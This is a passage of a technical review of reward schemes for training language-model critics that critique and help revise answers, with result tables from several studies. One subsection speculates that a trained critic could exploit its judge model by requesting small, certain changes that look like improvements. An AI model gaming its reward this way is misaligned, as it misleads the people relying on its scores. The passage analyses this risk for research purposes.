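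Yu and colleagues applied the idea to tasks without tests, using critique utility, the chance that a judge prefers the revision to the initial answer. Their method, RCO, does not generate new critiques as the critic improves. It collects them all in advance: for each critic, four critiques of each of 8,000 answers and five revisions per critique, making 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgements. It then trains the critic towards the probabilities

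p*(c) = p(c) × exp(CU(c)/β) / Z,

where p(c) is the untrained critic's probability of writing critique c, CU(c) is the critique's utility, β controls how far the critic may move, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one critique has a utility of 0.8 and another 0.4, the first should become exp(0.4/β) times more likely relative to the second. With β = 0.2, that is a factor of about 7.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the same critics on a judge model's preferences between critiques, with no revisions involved. They tested everything with GPT-4 as the judge, although a different model had supplied the training judgements. These are the average utilities over five tasks, from dialogue to code:

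| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferences between critiques | Trained on critique utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

The revisers scored 72.6 when they improved their own answers without a critic. Three of the five untrained critics scored below this baseline, and critics trained on preferences beat it by less than a point on average. Critics trained on utility beat it by 6 to 12 points. This margin is a better measure of what their critiques added than their gain over the untrained critics.

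The untrained critics look better on a second measure, GPT-4's rating of each revision from 1 to 10. Revisions made without a critic scored 5.97, and only UltraCM-13B did worse before training (5.83). Utility measures how often a revision wins, not by how much, so a critic that causes large improvements and a few failures can score lower than one that causes only small, safe improvements. The trained critics did better on both measures.

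The comparison with preference training does not isolate the effect of judging revisions instead of critiques. Training on utility used a numerical score for all four critiques, with each score based on ten judgements, while preference training used only two pairwise comparisons per answer and a different algorithm. Some of the difference in results may come from the amount of information each method received.

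### Overcautious and overeager critics

Xi and colleagues found that rewarding revisions alone could produce disappointing critics. In preliminary experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model and school-level mathematics problems, they tried three rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong
- the same, minus the correctness of the initial answer
- 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

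Each of the first two rewards made the critic conservative. It encouraged the reviser to leave answers alone, so fewer right answers became wrong, but not many wrong ones became right. The third reward made the critic aggressive, which led the reviser to fix more wrong answers but put more right ones at risk of becoming wrong. All three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened them on the other.

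A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that, as far as the critic can tell, an initial answer has a probability q of being right. If the critic approves it, the reviser leaves it alone, so the expected reward is q. If the critic rejects it, the reviser breaks a right answer with probability b and fixes a wrong one with probability f, so the expected reward is

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)f.

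Rejecting the answer therefore pays whenever

q < f/(f + b).

The critic gets the most reward on average by rejecting answers whose probability of being right is below a threshold. With a reviser that rarely fixes wrong answers (f = 0.05) and is easily misled into changing right ones (b = 0.20), the threshold is 0.2, so the critic does best to approve an answer that is 75% likely to be wrong. With a better reviser (f = 0.30, b = 0.10), the threshold is 0.75, so the critic does best to reject an answer that is 70% likely to be right. Subtracting the initial answer's correctness from the reward changes neither threshold. Reducing the reward for keeping a right answer to 0.2 raises the thresholds to about 0.56 and 0.94, so the critic rejects more answers in both cases.

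These critics are doing the right thing in the sense that their verdicts lead this reviser to produce as many correct answers as it can. But a critic can become more willing to approve or reject answers in general much more easily than it can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can collect the easy reward and then stop improving. Xi and colleagues also saw training collapse in some cases.

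Their solution, Critique-RL, has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and nobody revises anything. In the second, the reward is

R(y) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0),

with a penalty for moving far from the critic that the first stage produced. Here R(y) is 1 if the revised answer is right. The first stage improved verdicts on right and wrong answers alike, and the second kept most of that while making the critiques more useful to the reviser.

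This seems to conflict with CTRL, where a reward based only on revisions led to more fixes and fewer breaks. But Xie and colleagues' critic had already learned from critiques based on test results, which raised its verdict score by seven points before reinforcement learning began. So CTRL may also have trained verdicts first, using a different method.

#### Does the order of training matter?

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, the work on generated web pages mentioned earlier, offers a newer test of the two-stage design. One 9-billion-parameter model writes a page, critiques the code without running it, and revises it. The critic's verdict is a list of which requirements the page meets, and its other reward is the average improvement over three revisions. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* compares several ways of combining these rewards on two benchmarks. The scores are out of 100,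 for the first draft and then the revision:

| Reward for the critic | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, only a trained reviser | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |
| Verdicts only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

Training verdicts first gave the best final pages on both benchmarks, but it also gave the best first drafts, which no critic had seen. On WebRise, revision added 2.4 points with the staged critic and 4.4 with no critic. On WebGen-Bench, the critic trained only on improvement gave the largest gain from revision, 11.9 points. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because better drafts leave less to fix. The results support staged training as a way to get good web pages, but they provide little evidence about whether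 it produces better critiques. Testing that would require every critic to work on the same drafts, with one fixed reviser.

### Paying separately for the verdict and the fix

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) began with the usual shortcut of imitating a stronger model. The researchers had that model write critiques, removed those with wrong verdicts or obvious leaked solutions, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the roughly 10,000 that remained. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The researchers found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through poor reasoning, and that its advice was vague or just restated the problem.

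The 80.6% is also less impressive than it sounds, because only 14.4% of the initial answers were right. A critic that rejected every answer would have been about 86% accurate on a typical sample of them. But the same thing happened with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a stronger model that got about half its initial answers right. Imitation raised its verdict accuracy from 71.5% to 78.9%, while its accuracy after revision fell slightly, from 52.1% to 51.4%.

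RefCritic then uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. A right verdict earns 1. If the initial answer was wrong and the critic said so, the critic also earns λ times the share of revisions that are right. With λ = 1, the possible rewards are:

| Initial answer | Critic approves it | Critic rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1, plus the share of revisions that are right |

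A false alarm now gets no reward, even if the reviser ignores it and keeps the right answer. The critic also has much less reason to become overcautious. By the same reasoning as before, rejecting has the higher expected reward when q is below (1 + f)/(2 + f), where f is now the expected share of successful revisions. This threshold is 0.51 for a reviser that fixes 5% of wrong answers and 0.57 for one that fixes 30%, so the best verdict no longer depends heavily on the reviser. This reward does not discourage answer leakage, although the reviser sees only the critic's suggestions, not the long reasoning behind them.

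To save computation, Tang, Xiang and colleagues trained with the verdict reward alone before adding the revision reward. The table gives the share of correct answers after one round of revision. In each pair, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-14B and the second is for the DeepSeek model. Each model used a critic built from itself.

| Training | AIME25 | AIME24 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
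| Initial answers, no revision | 14.4 / 49.1 | 13.7 / 67.6 | 45.8 / 77.7 |
| Imitation | 15.0 / 51.3 | 15.2 / 71.4 | 46.6 / 78.7 |
| Then the verdict reward | 18.5 / 55.1 | 19.1 / 73.5 | 51.4 / 80.4 |
| Then both rewards | 21.2 / 56.3 | 23.0 / 72.8 | 55.7 / 80.3 |

For Qwen, nearly 60% of the total gain on each set came before the critic received any reward for revisions. For the DeepSeek model, the reward for revisions added 1.2 points on one set and slightly lowered the score on the other two, perhaps because that model already reasons at length. The model in the last row also had more training than the one in the row above it, so extra training on verdicts might have produced some of the same gain.

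These results are surprising given that imitation failed. Imitation and reinforcement learning both trained critics to give correct verdicts, but only reinforcement learning made the revisions much better. Perhaps reinforcement learning teaches a critic to check the answer, while imitation teaches it what a good critique looks like. If so, how a critic learns to give verdicts matters more than how accurate those verdicts are.

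#### Training the reviser instead

Whether criticism turns a right answer wrong depends on the reviser as well as the critic. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model to respond better to criticism of its own answers to science questions. The criticism comes from templates that challenge the answer, praise it or ask the model to check it, regardless of whether the answer is right, so the model can't do well by following the tone. The reward is 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. Abandoning a right answer therefore scores 1.6 points less than keeping it, while fixing a wrong one scores 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong.

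After training, average accuracy following criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Some of the improvement comes from a separate model that tidies up the final answer. Xu and colleagues report that rewarding only the final answer achieved little, because the model corrected more wrong answers but also changed more right answers to wrong ones, and the two effects cancelled out. A reviser trained this way would presumably work well with a critic, but it could also hide the critic's false alarms. Scoring the critic only by this reviser's revisions would then do less to discourage false alarms.

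### Asking whether the critique caused the improvement

When a revision improves, the critique may not deserve the credit, and when it doesn't, the reviser may be at fault. Kim and colleagues try to deal with both cases in a reward they call TAISCORE. A judge model reads the task, the initial answer, the critique and the revision together. It first rates:

- whether the critique names a real and important weakness and says what to do about it
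- whether the reviser followed the critique
- whether the revision improved the weakness that the critique addressed
- whether both texts stayed faithful to the task

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which becomes the reward. The four ratings only make the judge consider each question before scoring, and no formula combines them.

Kim and colleagues trained three copies of an 8-billion-parameter critic with different rewards and gave their critiques to the same reviser. One reward depended only on whether the judge preferred the revision to the initial answer, and another only on the judge's rating of the critique. The third is explained below. The first column shows how much a revision raised the WritingBench score, and the second shows that gain minus the 1.01 points gained with a fixed, generic critique.

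| Reward used to train the critic | Gain from revision | Gain beyond a generic critique | Model's score after learning from revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained critic with about 120 billion parameters) | 1.49 | 0.48 | 75.41 |
| Rating of the critique | 1.90 | 0.89 | 75.18 |
| Whether the revision was better | 2.11 | 1.10 | 75.63 |
| TAISCORE | 2.78 | 1.77 | 75.96 |

TAISCORE clearly did best of the three rewards, but it also had a finer scale than the reward for better revisions, which could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If revisions beat the initial answer 85% of the time, all four critiques would earn 1 in about half the groups, and the critic would learn nothing from those groups. Scoring the revision from 1 to 10 without showing the judge the critique would test whether the finer scale explains the result. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because the reward for critique quality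 averaged six ten-point ratings and still did worst.

For the last column, the researchers trained the original model, which had scored 72.33, on 6,000 revisions per critic that a judge preferred to the initial answers. TAISCORE's lead over the reward for better revisions fell from 0.67 to 0.33 points, and the untrained critic overtook the one trained on critique ratings. Selecting only successful revisions discards the results of bad critiques, so the number of bad critiques a critic writes matters less.

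#### Can the critic fool the judge?

The reward is only as reliable as the judge it depends on. In the test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 usually agreed with the judge used in training, so the reward doesn't merely reflect one model's preferences. But that test used critiques written before the critic was trained. Training favours whatever the judge scores highly, including critiques it overrates, so the two judges might agree less about the trained critic's work. Repeating the test after training would show whether the critic had learned to exploit the judge.

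TAISCORE might be especially likely to encourage safe critiques because it rewards a critique for being followed. A critic could request a small change that the reviser will certainly make and that looks like an improvement. The judge is supposed to mark down trivial requests, but it may fail to detect them. A reward based only on the final answer gives the critic less reason to make such requests.

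#### Matching the critic to the reviser

Because TAISCORE depends on what the reviser can do, a critic trained with this score learns to suit its reviser. In the matching experiment described earlier, the critic trained with the intended reviser led to the largest gain, 3.63 points. The untrained critic, a much larger model with 120 billion parameters, led to a gain of 3.08 points (75.41 − 72.33), more than the critics trained with other revisers.

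The reviser also changes if it learns from the revisions, and a critic suited to the old version may then suggest too little improvement. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the critic and the reviser alternately over three rounds, using the same total amount of data. This raised the final score from 75.96 to 76.72. However, the resulting critic may be less useful to other revisers, including people, which none of these experiments tested.

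### Filtering a weak critic's critiques

In all the systems so far that train a critic, the reward changes what the critic writes. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, keep the critic unchanged during this process and use correction success to decide which of its critiques are worth learning from. Their aim is scalable oversight, so the critic is weaker than the model it criticises. They keep a critique only if the stronger model's revision is right and the critique passes a rubric for relevance and usefulness. They require both because a right revision alone could let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement.

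If the initial answer was right and the revision kept it, the critique passes the filter's first check regardless of its content, so the rubric has to catch any critique that reports errors that don't exist.

The critique changes the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to the next word of an answer. Jin and colleagues then train the model to reproduce the changed probabilities without seeing the critique. They collect new answers and critiques and repeat the process.

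Before training anything, they tested how much a critique's quality mattered. The critic was Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and the reviser was Phi-4, with 14 billion. For each problem they made 16 attempts and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, the results were:

| What the stronger model received | Solved within 16 attempts |
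|---|---|
| Nothing (initial answers only) | 83.8% |
| A critique of each answer | 90.4% |
| One critique that had led to a fix, reused for all 16 answers | 92.4% |
| One random critique, reused | 87.4% |
| One critique that had led to a break, reused | 83.3% |

Jin and colleagues take the success of the reused critiques as a sign that good advice applies to many different answers. Answer leakage would explain that success just as well. The best critiques were chosen because they had led to a right answer, and a critique that names the right option would help with every attempt at the same question.

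The test is also lenient, because a critique isn't penalized for turning 15 right answers wrong if the sixteenth stays right. With a single attempt, critiques raised accuracy on GPQA only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, they raised it from 61.6% to 72.1%. But the score was 68.3% even with the worst critiques, so much of that gain may come from having a second try. The experiment needed a control with no critique to check this.

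Training raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to a best of 68.7%, where it remained at the end. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell back to 39.3% after ten. Jin and colleagues report the 42.7% figure, but they chose it using the same questions, so 39.3% is probably a fairer guide. They also didn't train with either half of the filter removed, so it isn't clear how much the rubric helped.

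The earlier objection to using closed-loop scoring for oversight also applies to this method, because the filter requires the right answer even though the critic doesn't.

### Why verdict and quality terms came back

RCO and the second stage of CTRL base the critic's reward only on the revision. Most of the other systems also score the critique itself, using either its verdict or a judgement of its quality. One explanation is that correction success can credit a critique that the reviser ignored, and gives the critic an incentive to approve answers that are probably wrong if the reviser can't fix them. Scoring the critique as well removes some of this misplaced reward.

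Another explanation is that correction success is the right measure but too noisy to learn from. The same critique can lead to a good revision or a bad one, so its reward depends partly on chance, whereas the reviser has no effect on whether its verdict is correct. Rewarding correct verdicts could then help by giving the critic a steadier signal, even if the only goal is correct answers. The RefCritic results fit this explanation, since training on verdicts alone produced more than half of Qwen's gain in correction.

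Both explanations are probably partly true. If noise is the main problem, more revisions per critique should make the extra terms unnecessary, and correction success would remain a sound way to compare finished critics over many problems. If the reward itself is the problem, more revisions would only make the critic learn the wrong behavior faster. The calculation for overcautious critics supports the second explanation, because it uses expected rewards, which contain no noise.

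A direct test would train critics with 1, 5 and 50 revisions per critique, with and without a verdict reward, and see whether the benefit of the verdict reward disappears as the number of revisions increases. The final evaluation would also need a measure other than correction success, such as having people check whether the critiques are true, because correction success alone could show which reward leads to more correct answers but not which leads to better criticism.
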